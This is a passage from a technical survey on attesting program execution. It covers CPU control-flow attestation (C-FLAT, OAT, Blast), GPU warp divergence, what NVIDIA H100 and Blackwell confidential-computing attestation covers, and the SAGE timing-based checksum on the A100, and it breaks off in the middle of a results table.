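# Tracing and Attesting Kernel Execution Inside GPUs

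## How CPUs record execution and how a GPU runs a kernel

Remote attestation is a procedure in which one computer, the prover, gives signed evidence about its own state to another, the verifier, which checks it. Most attestation happens at launch. A trusted component on the prover computes a cryptographic hash of the code it is about to start and signs it, and the verifier compares that hash with the one it expects. If they match, the verifier knows which program the prover loaded, but not what the program did after it started.

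Attestation on graphics processing units (GPUs) has only begun to go beyond checks made at launch. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier GPU methods only confirm that a program is unmodified when it loads, and give little assurance about its behaviour while it runs. Its prototype follows the path of a running GPU program using added tracing code. Attestation is further along on CPUs, many of which contain hardware that records the path a program takes. Researchers have built signed reports from such records since 2016. How far GPUs could do the same depends partly on how these CPU methods work and partly on how differently a GPU executes a program.

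### An unmodified program on a forbidden path

Take a program of five basic blocks, a basic block being a run of instructions without a branch.

```
      A      read a request, check the sender's permission
     / \
    B   C    B: privileged command    C: ordinary command
     \ /
      D      write the result
      |
      E      exit
```

The diagram is the program's control-flow graph (CFG), a map of its blocks and the permitted jumps between them. It allows two paths, A-B-D-E and A-C-D-E. Suppose that B and C are subroutines that return to D, and that C copies the request into a buffer. An attacker sends a request that is too long for the buffer. The excess bytes overwrite the return address, the stored location where execution should continue after C, and the processor goes from C to B instead of D. The run is A-C-B-D-E, and an ordinary user has executed a privileged command. The attack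 does not change the code, so the code's hash still matches.

*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) uses a program much like this one to show why a code hash is not enough. Real attacks of this kind chain together many fragments of legitimate code, a technique called return-oriented programming. Measuring code only at launch leaves the same gap inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TEE measures its contents once, after initialisation, and so misses an exploit that arrives later.

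The attacker could also leave the return address alone and overwrite the variable that holds the sender's permission. Block A then sends the request to B, and the path is A-B-D-E. Every jump in this path is legal, but it is the wrong path for this sender.

Control-flow integrity (CFI) blocks a forbidden jump as it happens but reports nothing. It would catch the jump from C to B but not the changed variable. Control-flow attestation (CFA) lets every jump happen and reports the path to the verifier. A verifier who knows that the request came from an ordinary user can tell that A-B-D-E should not have occurred. Neither method helps if the attacker changes only a data pointer, so that C reads somebody else's file and returns normally, because the path is still A-C-D-E, as expected. Abera and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope, as does nearly all later work.

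### What a CPU trace unit records

Attesting an execution path requires a record of it. Intel Processor Trace, which first appeared in Intel's fifth-generation Core processors, is a hardware unit that writes a compressed log of control flow while the program runs. The log can be heavily compressed because most of the path can be worked out from the program itself. Between branches the processor executes instructions in order, and an unconditional jump to a fixed address always has the same target, so neither needs an entry. A conditional branch is either taken or not taken, which takes about one bit to record. Only an indirect branch, whose target the program computes as it runs, needs an address.

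For the toy program, the trace of a normal run contains one bit for the branch at the end of A and a record of the return to D. A decoder reconstructs the rest of the path from a copy of the binary. It starts at A, follows the instructions until it reaches the conditional branch, reads one bit, follows the branch to C, and continues until it needs the next entry. In the hijacked run, the return record would contain the address of B, so the decoded path would include the jump.

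Decoding a trace requires the exact binary that ran. The Linux manual's *perf-intel-pt(1)* page warns that programs that generate or modify their own code are hard to decode, because the image that ran may no longer exist. According to the same page, tracing produces hundreds of megabytes per second per core, and decoding is two or three orders of magnitude slower than capture, so one second of execution can take from minutes to a quarter of an hour to decode. Data is lost when the software that empties the buffer falls behind.

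Arm's equivalent is CoreSight, a family of debug and trace components. Arm's smallest processors have a simpler Micro Trace Buffer, which stores the source and destination addresses of every jump in a small memory and overwrites the oldest entries when it is full.

None of these tracing units signs its output. Engineers designed them for debugging and performance work, and on Linux, Intel's unit produces an ordinary file. Whoever controls the operating system can pause the tracing, switch off the branch packets, edit the file or substitute one from another run. A remote verifier therefore has no proof that a trace is accurate, even when it is.

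### From a record to a signed report

C-FLAT was the first system to close that gap, for small embedded devices. A rewriting tool replaces every branch in an Arm program with a detour through a tracer, which switches the processor into the secure world of TrustZone, Arm's TEE. An isolated measurement engine there updates a running hash,

H_new = H(H_previous, N),

where N identifies the block just executed and the chain starts from zero. After A-C-D-E the engine holds H(H(H(H(0, A), C), D), E), and any other sequence of blocks gives a different value. The verifier has sent a random challenge along with its request. The engine signs the final hash together with the challenge, using a key that only it can reach, and the verifier looks the hash up in a table of legitimate paths.

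Loops can make the number of valid hashes impractically large. If D jumps back to A for the next request, 20 requests allow 2^20 legal sequences of B and C, over a million, each with its own hash. C-FLAT therefore starts a fresh chain at every iteration and counts how often each distinct chain occurs. For the toy program, the loop part of the report consists of at most two hashes and two counts, however many requests arrive. However, the counts do not preserve the order in which the two paths ran.

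Abera and colleagues tried it on the controller of a syringe pump, a program of 13,000 instructions. Tracing added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed half a millilitre and 4.8 seconds when it dispensed two millilitres, which hardly matters for a pump that delivers such volumes over an hour. One of their attacks changed the variable that sets the dose. Execution still followed the CFG, but the pump's motor loop runs once per unit of fluid, so the loop count in the signed report revealed the tampering.

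Several later systems kept the principle but record execution differently. *LO-FAT* (2017) computes the hash in extra circuitry beside the processor core, which removes the detours but requires a new chip. *OAT* (2018) returns to something like a processor trace, but produces it in software. It records one bit per conditional branch, an address for each indirect call, and a chained hash of the return addresses. Its verifier uses the bits to step through the program abstractly, without enumerating all possible paths. *TRACES* (2024) authenticates a full log of jumps together with the code image, so the verifier receives the path and its program as a single object.

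The reported overheads were modest because the traced stretches were short. Yadav and Ganapathy (2023), in *Whole-Program Control-Flow Path Attestation*, applied the methods of C-FLAT and OAT to entire programs from a standard embedded benchmark suite. Under C-FLAT's method, one checksum program would have switched into the TEE about 872 million times. They measured 190 microseconds per switch on a Raspberry Pi 3, so the switching would have added about 46 hours to a program that otherwise finishes in under 35 seconds.

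Their own system, Blast, writes its log into the program's ordinary memory, protects that memory with added checks, and passes the log to the TEE only when half of it is full. It also numbers paths rather than branches. In the toy program, the jump from A to B adds 0 to a counter and the jump from A to C adds 1, so a single integer at the end identifies the whole path. Blast brought the average overhead down to 67 percent. But for GPUs, the lack of multi-threading support is a serious limitation. The Blast prototype handles only single-threaded programs, and Yadav and Ganapathy note that C-FLAT and OAT, as published, do not work on multi-threaded ones.

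A hardware trace unit can take over the recording if something trusted signs the result. In *RAP-Track* (Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes), code in TrustZone's secure world hashes the program, locks its memory against writing and starts the Micro Trace Buffer. When the program ends, the same code signs the log, the program hash and the verifier's challenge. Without filtering, the buffer records too much, and its logs on the test programs were 1.9 to 217 times as large as those of a software scheme. *RAP-Track* therefore moves every branch whose outcome is uncertain into one region of memory, and a second debug unit switches the buffer on only while the processor is executing there. Earlier work that the paper describes built attestation on Intel Processor Trace, but had to cover only one target function to keep the log manageable.

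Shorter evidence tends to be harder for the verifier to check. If the evidence is a single hash, the verifier needs the correct hash for every possible path, including every possible number of loop iterations (*LightFAt*, 2024). *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) shows that in the worst case, the effort of checking C-FLAT's evidence grows as 2^|V|, where |V| is the number of basic blocks. For a full log, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of branches executed, but the prover has to store and send the whole log. *ENOLA*'s own scheme shrinks the report to one count per block plus two hashes, but the verifier's worst case is still exponential. The paper notes that real programs rarely come near these bounds.

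The device also has to transmit a long log before it runs out of memory. In *control-flow auditing*, a stricter variant, the trusted component interrupts the program when the log is full. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), the program resumes only after the verifier has confirmed receipt. These pauses are tolerable on a device such as a thermostat.

### From the application to the processor blocks

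To use a GPU, an application running on the CPU copies data into GPU memory and launches a kernel, which is a program that many GPU threads run at once. This kind of kernel is unrelated to an operating system kernel. The launch specifies the number of threads and their arrangement. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes how threads form blocks of equal size, which in turn form a grid. These thread blocks are unrelated to the basic blocks of a CFG.

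A GPU contains tens or hundreds of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the processors that do the computing. All threads of a thread block run on the same SM, normally until they finish. The thread blocks of a grid may run in any order, in parallel or one after another, and a correct kernel must not depend on how they are scheduled.

C-FLAT's single hash chain would fail on a GPU because two untampered runs of the same kernel on the same input can interleave their thread blocks differently, and one chain over the whole grid would then give two different results. The record has to be split into many separate parts, and the verifier has to know how many to expect. A launch of 4,096 thread blocks with 256 threads each has 1,048,576 threads.

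Within a thread block, the hardware handles threads in groups of 32, which NVIDIA calls warps (AMD's equivalent is the wave). The launch above therefore has 32,768 warps. The threads of a warp issue the same instruction together, each on its own data. The warp is the natural unit for recording execution because one entry covers all 32 threads as long as they take the same path through the code.

Source code becomes those instructions in two steps. A compiler first produces PTX, which NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* defines as a virtual instruction set, an abstraction over what the hardware executes. A second compiler then turns PTX into SASS, the native machine code. This second step can happen in advance or just before the launch, when a compiler in NVIDIA's driver does it. An application file may contain SASS, PTX, or both.

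The difference matters for evidence because a hash of the PTX does not establish which instructions ran. *Control Flow Management in Modern GPUs* (Abaie Shoushtary, Tubella Murgadas and Gonzalez, 2024) counts 5 control-flow instructions in PTX and 20 in the SASS of NVIDIA's Turing generation. The second compiler also optimises the code and may rearrange the branches. A CFG for checking a trace therefore has to come from the SASS.

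At launch, the application calls NVIDIA's runtime library, which picks a suitable SASS image, transfers it to GPU memory and passes a launch command to the driver. The driver submits the command to the GPU, which runs closed-source NVIDIA firmware, and a hardware scheduler assigns each thread block to an SM. According to Lindenmeier and colleagues, the runtime never checks that the image it dispatches is the kernel the programmer intended. So an attacker with some control over the application can swap one genuine kernel for another, or change the number of threads, and every individual hash will still be correct.

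C-FLAT and its successors assume that a processor refuses to execute writable memory. NVIDIA's GPU memory also lacks the permission bit needed to enforce this, and researchers have demonstrated that a buffer overflow inside a kernel can overwrite a return address and redirect execution.

### One branch, eight threads

If some threads of a warp take a branch and others do not, the warp diverges. The hardware runs one group while it masks off the other, then switches. An active mask, with one bit per thread, marks which threads are executing at a given moment.

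Suppose a warp of eight threads runs the toy program, and each thread handles its own request. Threads 0, 1 and 2 have requests from administrators and should go to B, while the other five should go to C. The branch instruction jumps to C if the permission check fails and otherwise falls through to B. Suppose also that the hardware runs the threads that jump to C before those that fall through to B.

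| Step | Basic block | Active mask, threads 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 11111111 |
| 2 | C | 00011111 |
| 3 | B | 11100000 |
| 4 | D | 11111111 |
| 5 | E | 11111111 |

Without the masks, the record is A-C-B-D-E. On the CPU, that sequence proved an attack, but here it comes from a legitimate run in which no thread went from C to B. With the masks, the verifier can tell that thread 0 took A-B-D-E and thread 5 took A-C-D-E. An accurate GPU record therefore needs the mask as well as the address, at least wherever threads diverge, and a conditional branch that takes one bit in a CPU trace can take 32 bits in a GPU trace.

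The rules that produce this order on older NVIDIA GPUs are fairly well understood. *Warp-Level CFG Construction for GPU Kernel WCET Analysis* (Jeanmougin, Sotin and colleagues, 2023) describes them for generations up to Maxwell and Pascal. The hardware keeps a stack, and each entry holds a mask and the address of the next instruction for the threads in that mask. Before the branch, an SSY instruction adds an entry that stores D as the meeting point for all eight threads. The branch then adds an entry for the three threads going to B and, on top of it, an entry for the five going to C. The five run C until they reach a SYNC instruction, which removes their entry from the stack. The three then run B and do the same. This leaves the entry for D with its full mask, and all eight threads continue together from there.

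If the compiler had left out the meeting point, each group would have run to the end separately, and the warp's record would be A-C-D-E-B-D-E. For this reason, Jeanmougin and colleagues build their CFGs for whole warps and add edges for the switches between groups. They add these edges only where their analysis cannot show that all threads agree on the condition. With fewer spurious edges in the graph, a verifier would accept fewer false paths.

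Newer GPUs are less predictable. Since the Volta generation, NVIDIA GPUs can interleave the two sides of a branch, and the threads may rejoin later than the first common block, or not at all, unless the program contains an explicit synchronisation instruction. NVIDIA warns programmers that even threads that take the same branch may not execute the next instruction together. The actual policy is unpublished, but Abaie Shoushtary and colleagues inferred one from experiments on Turing hardware. The control flow their model generates differs from the real traces by 1.03 percent on average, which is excellent for predicting performance. However, a verifier that required an exact match with such a model would constantly raise false alarms. It would instead have to check each thread's path and accept any order in which the hardware might have run the threads.

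NVIDIA also supports tile kernels, in which the programmer writes code for a whole thread block and the block follows a single control flow, so warp divergence does not arise. However, programmers choose between the tile and thread-level styles for each kernel, and some algorithms still need the thread-level style.

### Five tests for execution evidence

Execution evidence is any record or measurement offered as proof of what a kernel did while it ran. GPU systems produce several kinds, from timings to full instruction logs, and most were built for other purposes. The evidence must pass five tests to be of any use to a remote verifier.

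1. It is complete. The record covers every kernel in the job, every warp of each kernel and every branch whose outcome the code leaves open, or else it shows that something is missing. A trace buffer that silently overwrites its oldest entries fails.
2. It is protected from the code it describes. A hijacked kernel must not be able to alter or suppress its own record, and neither must the software that launched it. Pott and colleagues meet this on a CPU by keeping the measurements in a buffer that the traced program cannot reach.
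3. A trusted key signs it. The kernel and the machine's operator must have no way to use that key. The signature is also only as good as the trusted computing base (TCB) behind it, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the claim to hold.
4. It is fresh and bound to one job. The signature covers a challenge that the verifier has just chosen, which rules out the replay of an old report. It also covers the identity of the code and, on a GPU, the launch settings and the place of each kernel in the job.
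5. The verifier can check it against a reference. That may be a CFG, a known good run or a re-execution, but the comparison has to finish in reasonable time and must tolerate the differences in order that honest GPU runs show.

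## What NVIDIA's confidential GPUs attest

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported attestation since the H100, the first GPU of the Hopper generation. In confidential-computing mode (CC mode), an H100 isolates its memory from the host machine and produces a signed attestation report on request. The report identifies the chip, its firmware and its configuration, but contains nothing about the kernels that run afterwards.

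This gap exists because NVIDIA built CC mode to protect customers who rent GPUs from operators they do not trust. The customer's application runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU shields from the operator's software. A hardware firewall blocks outside access to most of the GPU's memory, and data crossing the PCIe bus between CPU and GPU is encrypted. Inside the GPU, kernels work on unencrypted data at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured a large matrix multiplication at 99.8 percent of its normal speed on a B300, a GPU from the later Blackwell generation. The customer already knows which kernels the application launches, and only needs to know that the GPU is genuine and sealed off from the operator. A regulator or business partner may want to know what the customer ran, but NVIDIA did not design CC mode to show them.

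### From a fused key to a signed report

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each chip's fuses during manufacture and destroys all other copies. A certificate ties the matching public key to NVIDIA's root certificate, so a verifier can tell a genuine GPU from an imitation.

When the GPU starts, each stage of the boot checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before running it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, traces the boot order on the H100. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, and on some boards an external security chip also checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The GSP then starts SEC2, a processor for security tasks. Because the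 GSP's firmware arrives with NVIDIA's driver, the FSP first verifies a small loader, and the loader verifies the main firmware. Hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset, according to the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

The GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware it has loaded. The new private key signs the reports, and the fused key signs a certificate for the new public key. The GPU repeats the derivation at every full reset and gets the same key pair unless the measured firmware has changed.

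A check of the GPU then runs as follows.

1. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, the nonce.
2. The GPU returns a signed report. It contains the nonce, 64 measurement records, and data that identify the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware on the card. Each record holds the hash of a measured component.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
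4. The verifier downloads two reference integrity manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. These are signed lists of the hashes that NVIDIA expects for each release. The verifier compares the records with them, and a single mismatch fails the check.
5. If everything matches, the customer marks the GPU as ready. With full CC mode on, the driver accepts no work before that.

### What the 64 records cover

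The records cover firmware, hardware configuration and a selection of registers, the small storage cells that hold the GPU's settings. NVIDIA's engineers chose registers that matter most for security, enough to show that the GPU has finished switching into CC mode. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be ideal, but they considered it impractical because of the amount of state and the difficulty of working out the correct values in advance.

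Even a small set of measurements can cause false alarms. A diagnostic procedure can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU. NVIDIA warned customers that this repair changes the measurements and that older drivers do not recognise the new values, so a GPU that works normally after the repair can fail attestation.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from the check. The latest version has 31 entries for each GPU, including the hardware model, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether the nonce and the measurements match, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging facilities are on. No entry covers the application's kernels, their launch order or the paths they took.

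NVIDIA could not close this gap just by adding kernel hashes to the manifests. It publishes the expected values with each driver and VBIOS release, before customers choose what to run, so a measurement that depended on the job could not match them. An H100 that has been idle since boot and one that has trained a model for a month should both pass attestation with the same firmware measurements.

The report does well on the five tests as evidence about firmware. A trusted key signs it, the host cannot alter it unnoticed, the nonce shows that it is fresh, and the manifests give the verifier a reference to compare it with. But it contains no evidence about execution, and the nonce ties it to a request for a report rather than to a job. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, which would show that the GPU still has the right firmware, but not what it did between checks.

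A verifier can learn more by adding evidence from the CPU, which attests the software that a CVM starts with. Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have submitted a draft to the IETF, an internet standards body, that defines a joint attestation result for Intel-based CVMs and NVIDIA GPUs. A verifier who knows all the software in the CVM can infer which kernels it should launch. But this inference fails if an attacker takes over the application after it starts, a problem that C-FLAT was designed to address on CPUs.

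The GPU's measurement hardware could support a record of kernel launches. The component that owns a storage slot can extend the slot's value but not overwrite it, which preserves a trace of how the measured state evolved. Extending a value usually means computing a chained hash, like the one C-FLAT computes over basic blocks.

In principle, a trusted component could extend a slot at every kernel launch with a hash of the machine code, the arguments and the launch settings. The verifier would receive the list of launches separately, recompute the chain and compare the result with the signed value. No manifest could contain that value in advance, but NVIDIA already measures security events and user policies that have no reference value, and leaves the CVM to confirm that they are as intended.

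A launch log would have to keep up with a high rate of launches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports results from a test program that imitates a language model generating text on a B200, another Blackwell GPU. Each step launched about 181 kernels and took 6.4 milliseconds in CC mode, so a log with one entry per launch would grow by roughly 28,000 entries per second.

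The step took only 2.6 milliseconds when submitted as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of operations that the application launches all at once. A log of submissions would then have one entry for 181 kernels, so it would also need a hash of the graph's contents. Even a complete launch log would not show which path each warp took through a kernel.

### Who controls execution after boot

A launch log needs a trusted component that detects every launch, and outsiders cannot easily tell which component does. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel-mode driver (the part that runs inside the operating system) and of the driver that manages shared memory. The GPU's firmware, the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver, which prepares launches for the application, remain closed-source.

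Gu and colleagues inferred how the system works by adding logging to the open drivers, loading a modified OpenSSL encryption library to record how NVIDIA's closed driver used it, and comparing their observations with NVIDIA's patents. They arrived at the following division of work.

| Component | Role after boot |
|---|---|
| GSP | Runs NVIDIA's resource-management firmware and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
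| SEC2 | Verifies signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Move data and kernel code into and out of protected memory, encrypting or decrypting on the way |
| Command processor | Reads the settings of each launch and configures the SMs |

The driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from one shared secret, 32 of them for the copy engines. Some details are still uncertain, including which processor produces the attestation report. It is SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents and the FSP according to a talk by its engineers. According to a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver requests the signed measurements from the GSP. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between SEC2 and the FSP irrelevant to security because both belong to the trusted part of the GPU, but it would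 matter to anyone who wanted to add a launch log to the report.

A kernel launch passes mostly through closed components. The user-mode driver uses a copy engine to move the kernel's SASS into GPU memory. It also fills in a launch structure with the grid and block sizes and the addresses of the code and arguments. The command processor reads this structure, and then the hardware scheduler takes over.

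NVIDIA states in a post about the H100 that CC mode encrypts and signs all kernels and command buffers before they cross the bus. Gu and colleagues saw the driver fetch keys suited to this purpose but could not observe the rest of the process, and they rated the confidentiality and integrity of this path as unknown. If the protection works as NVIDIA describes, the host cannot substitute a different kernel, but a compromised application inside the CVM still can, because it holds the keys and the GPU has no list of permitted kernels.

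#### What the host can still see and change

The GPU's firewall lets the host see very little of the chip. Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte window through which host software reaches the control registers, using about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With CC mode off, 7.94 percent of the fields returned a value and 80.25 percent returned an error code. With CC mode on, 99.78 percent read as zero and only 1,042 fields returned a value.

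A zero could mean either that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. No public documentation explains what the 1,042 visible fields do, and Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain why they need to stay accessible. The scan results are reassuring for customers who worry about a host spying on them, but they also mean that an outside monitor could not reconstruct what the GPU is doing from its registers.

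The driver's calls to the GSP's firmware are less well protected. Their content is encrypted, but the data that track the queue stay in ordinary shared memory, where the host can read and change them. Gu and colleagues conclude that a malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or omit calls, which could partly undermine the integrity of execution. They infer this from the exposed fields and do not report an attack that changed the outcome of a real job. These calls manage the GPU's resources and do not carry kernels. Still, a launch log that relied on a similar queue would need sequence numbers covered by its signature, because otherwise it could look complete while missing entries.

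SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, so the signals it sends to report that it has finished wiping memory are unprotected. A verifier should not accept such a signal as proof that the memory was wiped. Gu and colleagues reported all of these findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it protect the queue data as well as the content.

### The counters that CC mode disables

In CC mode, the H100 disables its performance counters, which record how often events such as memory accesses or issued instructions occur while a kernel runs. Nertney explains that they are disabled because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. These counters are the best existing signals of what a GPU executed, but they are unavailable in the mode that lets it sign trustworthy evidence.

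The restriction extends to other tools. When Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested B200s in CC mode, NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler started but automatically turned off its tracing of GPU activity. The standard function for timing GPU work sometimes returned negative durations. Asad and Grunseid describe both effects as deliberate protection against leaks. They had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to see the timing of individual launches. This slowed the runs, so they measured speed separately. They could still time whole workloads and read a global clock on the GPU.

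At least part of this may be temporary. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list the timing functions as unsupported in CC mode but possible in a future release. They don't mention future support for the counters.

NVIDIA provides a third setting, CC-DevTools, for developers who need to profile their code. The host selects the setting, which takes effect when the GPU is reset.

| Setting | Isolation and encryption | Performance counters | Attestation |
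|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | Off | Available | Confidential-computing features inactive |
| CC-On | On | Disabled | Passes if all checks succeed |
| CC-DevTools | NVIDIA's descriptions differ | Enabled | Identifies the setting and fails |

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about how much protection CC-DevTools keeps. Nertney writes that all the encrypted paths stay on and only the access that developer tools need opens up. NVIDIA's post about the H100 describes it as a partial mode "with security protections disabled". *Known Issues*, in the documentation of NVIDIA's kernel profiler Nsight Compute, goes further and rules out profiling in any confidential-computing mode.

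An operator could select CC-DevTools without telling the customer. NVIDIA's release notes warn that a GPU in this setting is already marked as ready when it starts. It therefore accepts work from a customer who has skipped attestation. If the customer does attest the GPU, the result clearly identifies the setting and the check fails.

A verifier that accepted a GPU in CC-DevTools to get the counters would gain little, because the counters would still fail the tests of protection and signature. Profiling software reads them and the GPU's attestation key does not sign them, so a compromised CVM could replace the readings before passing them on.

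NVIDIA disables the counters because they could leak information, but they might still be usable as evidence if attackers could not read the values. Trusted firmware could collect the readings, sign them together with the verifier's nonce and encrypt them for the verifier. The customer would have to agree to this, since the verifier would learn something about the customer's work. The design would also have to prevent the timing and size of the messages from leaking information to the host. NVIDIA's list of claims does not include counter readings.

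### Blackwell and the links between GPUs

Blackwell has kept the main features of this design, including the restrictions on tracing that Asad and Grunseid encountered in 2026. The boot process has changed somewhat. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can now start the GSP, which the FSP did on Hopper.

NVIDIA's servers connect GPUs through fast direct links called NVLink, and NVSwitch chips route the traffic between them. For jobs that use several GPUs, Hopper has a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and four switches in a server to a single customer. This mode does not encrypt NVLink traffic, but NVIDIA says attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

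Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. Asad and Grunseid report that this reduces bandwidth by about 10 percent for the operations in which GPUs combine their results. Customers can also share one server. On a B300 machine, Yin and Wang found 15 predefined partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and they ran confidential workloads for two customers at the same time, each with its own two GPUs.

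Fabric Manager, a program on the operator's host, sets up these partitions and programs the switches. Yin and Wang point out that customers cannot yet attest it. Customers can check their CVM, each GPU's report and the apparent health of the links, but not which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it, or which routing tables it has loaded into the switches. For a job spread over eight GPUs, a verifier would therefore have eight valid reports but would still have to trust the operator about the connections between the GPUs. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that customers can attest, and signing the routing tables.

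NVIDIA also plans to replace the buffers shared by the CPU and GPU with direct, encrypted access to the CVM's memory. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell still used the buffers with driver version 590, although Linux gained initial support for the new method in February 2026. Direct access would remove some of the exposed data they found, but would not by itself add kernels to the attestation report. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Rubin platform as supporting confidential computing, and says the purpose of attestation is to verify identity and security posture.

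## SAGE, a software check of GPU code by timing

NVIDIA's hardware attestation began with the H100. In *SAGE* (2023), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues at ETH Zurich and KAUST tried to get similar assurance from software alone on the previous generation, the A100. A program on the GPU computes a checksum over its own code, and a verifier on the CPU checks the result and measures how long it took. An attacker who has altered the program can still compute the right checksum, but this takes extra instructions, which should make the result late.

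Attestation by timing started on CPUs. SWATT, a 2004 system for embedded devices, computed a checksum over a device's entire memory, which takes too long when the memory is large. Pioneer (2005) computed a checksum, tailored to the Pentium 4, over only a small verification function, which then started other code. SAGE applies Pioneer's approach to a GPU.

### A checksum that leaves no time to cheat

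The verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, inside an enclave created with SGX, one of Intel's TEEs. It copies the verification function into a buffer in GPU memory, sends a fresh random challenge for each SM and starts timing. Every GPU thread fills its registers with values derived from the challenge and then repeats a loop:

1. The thread requests a word D from the buffer. Its running checksum C determines which word.
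2. While it waits for the memory, it scrambles its other registers, alternating between X = X + (X << N) and X = X + (X >> N), where << and >> shift the bits left and right by N places.
3. When D arrives, the thread adds it to C.
4. The thread overwrites part of one of its own instructions with a value taken from C, then executes that instruction, C = C + (C >> N), with the new N.

At the end, the GPU adds up the results of all threads into a single 32-bit checksum. The verifier does the same computation on the CPU and compares the two checksums.

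Hiding a change takes extra time because the reads are unpredictable. An attacker who alters part of the function can keep the original words elsewhere and redirect reads to them. But C determines each address, so the attacker cannot know in advance which reads will hit the altered part and has to check every one.

SAGE mixes additions with shifts so that the result depends on the order of the steps, which prevents an attacker from shortening the computation by regrouping them. A long run of shifts might still have a mathematical shortcut, as some pseudorandom number generators do, so SAGE breaks up the runs with memory reads.

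The function also has to occupy the whole GPU, because an attacker could use idle hardware for extra computation. SAGE runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 SMs and gives each thread 32 registers, which uses up all 65,536 registers per SM. Any extra value has to go into shared memory, where access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.

Keeping the SMs busy is harder, since a read from main GPU memory takes at least 250 cycles. Each SM holds 64 warps and issues instructions from up to 4 of them per cycle, so each warp gets a turn once every 16 cycles. If a warp has X cycles of useful work and Y cycles of waiting, the other warps can fill the wait as long as Y is at most 15X. A warp therefore needs at least 17 cycles of useful work for each 250-cycle read.

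The self-modifying instruction addresses the *memory-copy attack*, in which the attacker leaves the original function in place for the checksum to read and runs an altered copy elsewhere. With self-modification, the attacker has to make every change in both the code that the checksum reads and the code that runs. Adding the program counter (the address of the current instruction) to the checksum would not help, because the altered copy could use the expected address instead of its own.

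NVIDIA's compilers could not produce code this efficient, so Ivanov and colleagues worked out the undocumented encoding of SASS and wrote a tool that generates it directly. Their checksum ran about 230 percent faster than the same code written in PTX and optimised by NVIDIA's assembler. If they had used the compiled version, an attacker with a similar tool would have had plenty of time to spare.

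### From the checksum to the user's kernel

A correct checksum that arrives on time shows that the genuine verification function is running. Everything sent afterwards still crosses a bus that the attacker may control, so the verifier and the GPU need a shared key. To establish one, SAGE adapts SAKE, a key-exchange protocol for sensor networks. SAKE treats the checksum as a short-lived secret because it assumes that only the genuine function can compute it within the time limit. In the protocol, H is a hash function, and g and p are public numbers.

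1. The verifier picks a random number a and computes v0 = g^a mod p, v1 = H(v0) and v2 = H(v1). It sends v2 as the challenge and starts timing.
2. The GPU computes the checksum c, picks a random r, and computes w0 = H(c‖r), w1 = H(w0) and w2 = H(w1), where ‖ joins two values. It returns w2 with an authentication code keyed with c, and the verifier stops timing.
3. The two sides reveal the earlier values of their chains in turn, and each checks that they hash to the values it already holds. Along the way, the GPU sends k = g^b mod p for a random b, with an authentication code keyed with w0. It reveals r only afterwards, which lets the verifier compute w0 and check that code.
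4. Both sides compute the shared key, g^(ab) mod p.

The A100 has no true random number generator, so SAGE extracts randomness from races between threads that write to the same variables. Collecting 256 bits takes about 8 milliseconds. The team checked the protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover, which confirmed that the key stays secret as long as the checksum works as a short-lived secret, an assumption that depends on the timing argument.

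In the 2022 preprint by Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, the verification function then hashes the user's kernel together with a random value from the verifier, and the verifier compares the result with the hash it expects. In the 2023 version, the enclave can also send the kernel and its data encrypted, with sequence numbers that prevent replay. The verification function itself then calls the kernel, so an attacker cannot substitute a different kernel between the check and the launch.

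### What the tests measured

Ivanov and colleagues tested four versions of the checksum on an A100. The first two ran the loop 100,000 times and the others 1,000 times.

| Version | Instructions in the loop | Average GPU time | Share of peak speed | Time to verify on an AMD / Intel CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modification | 428 | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| The same with one instruction added | 429 | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
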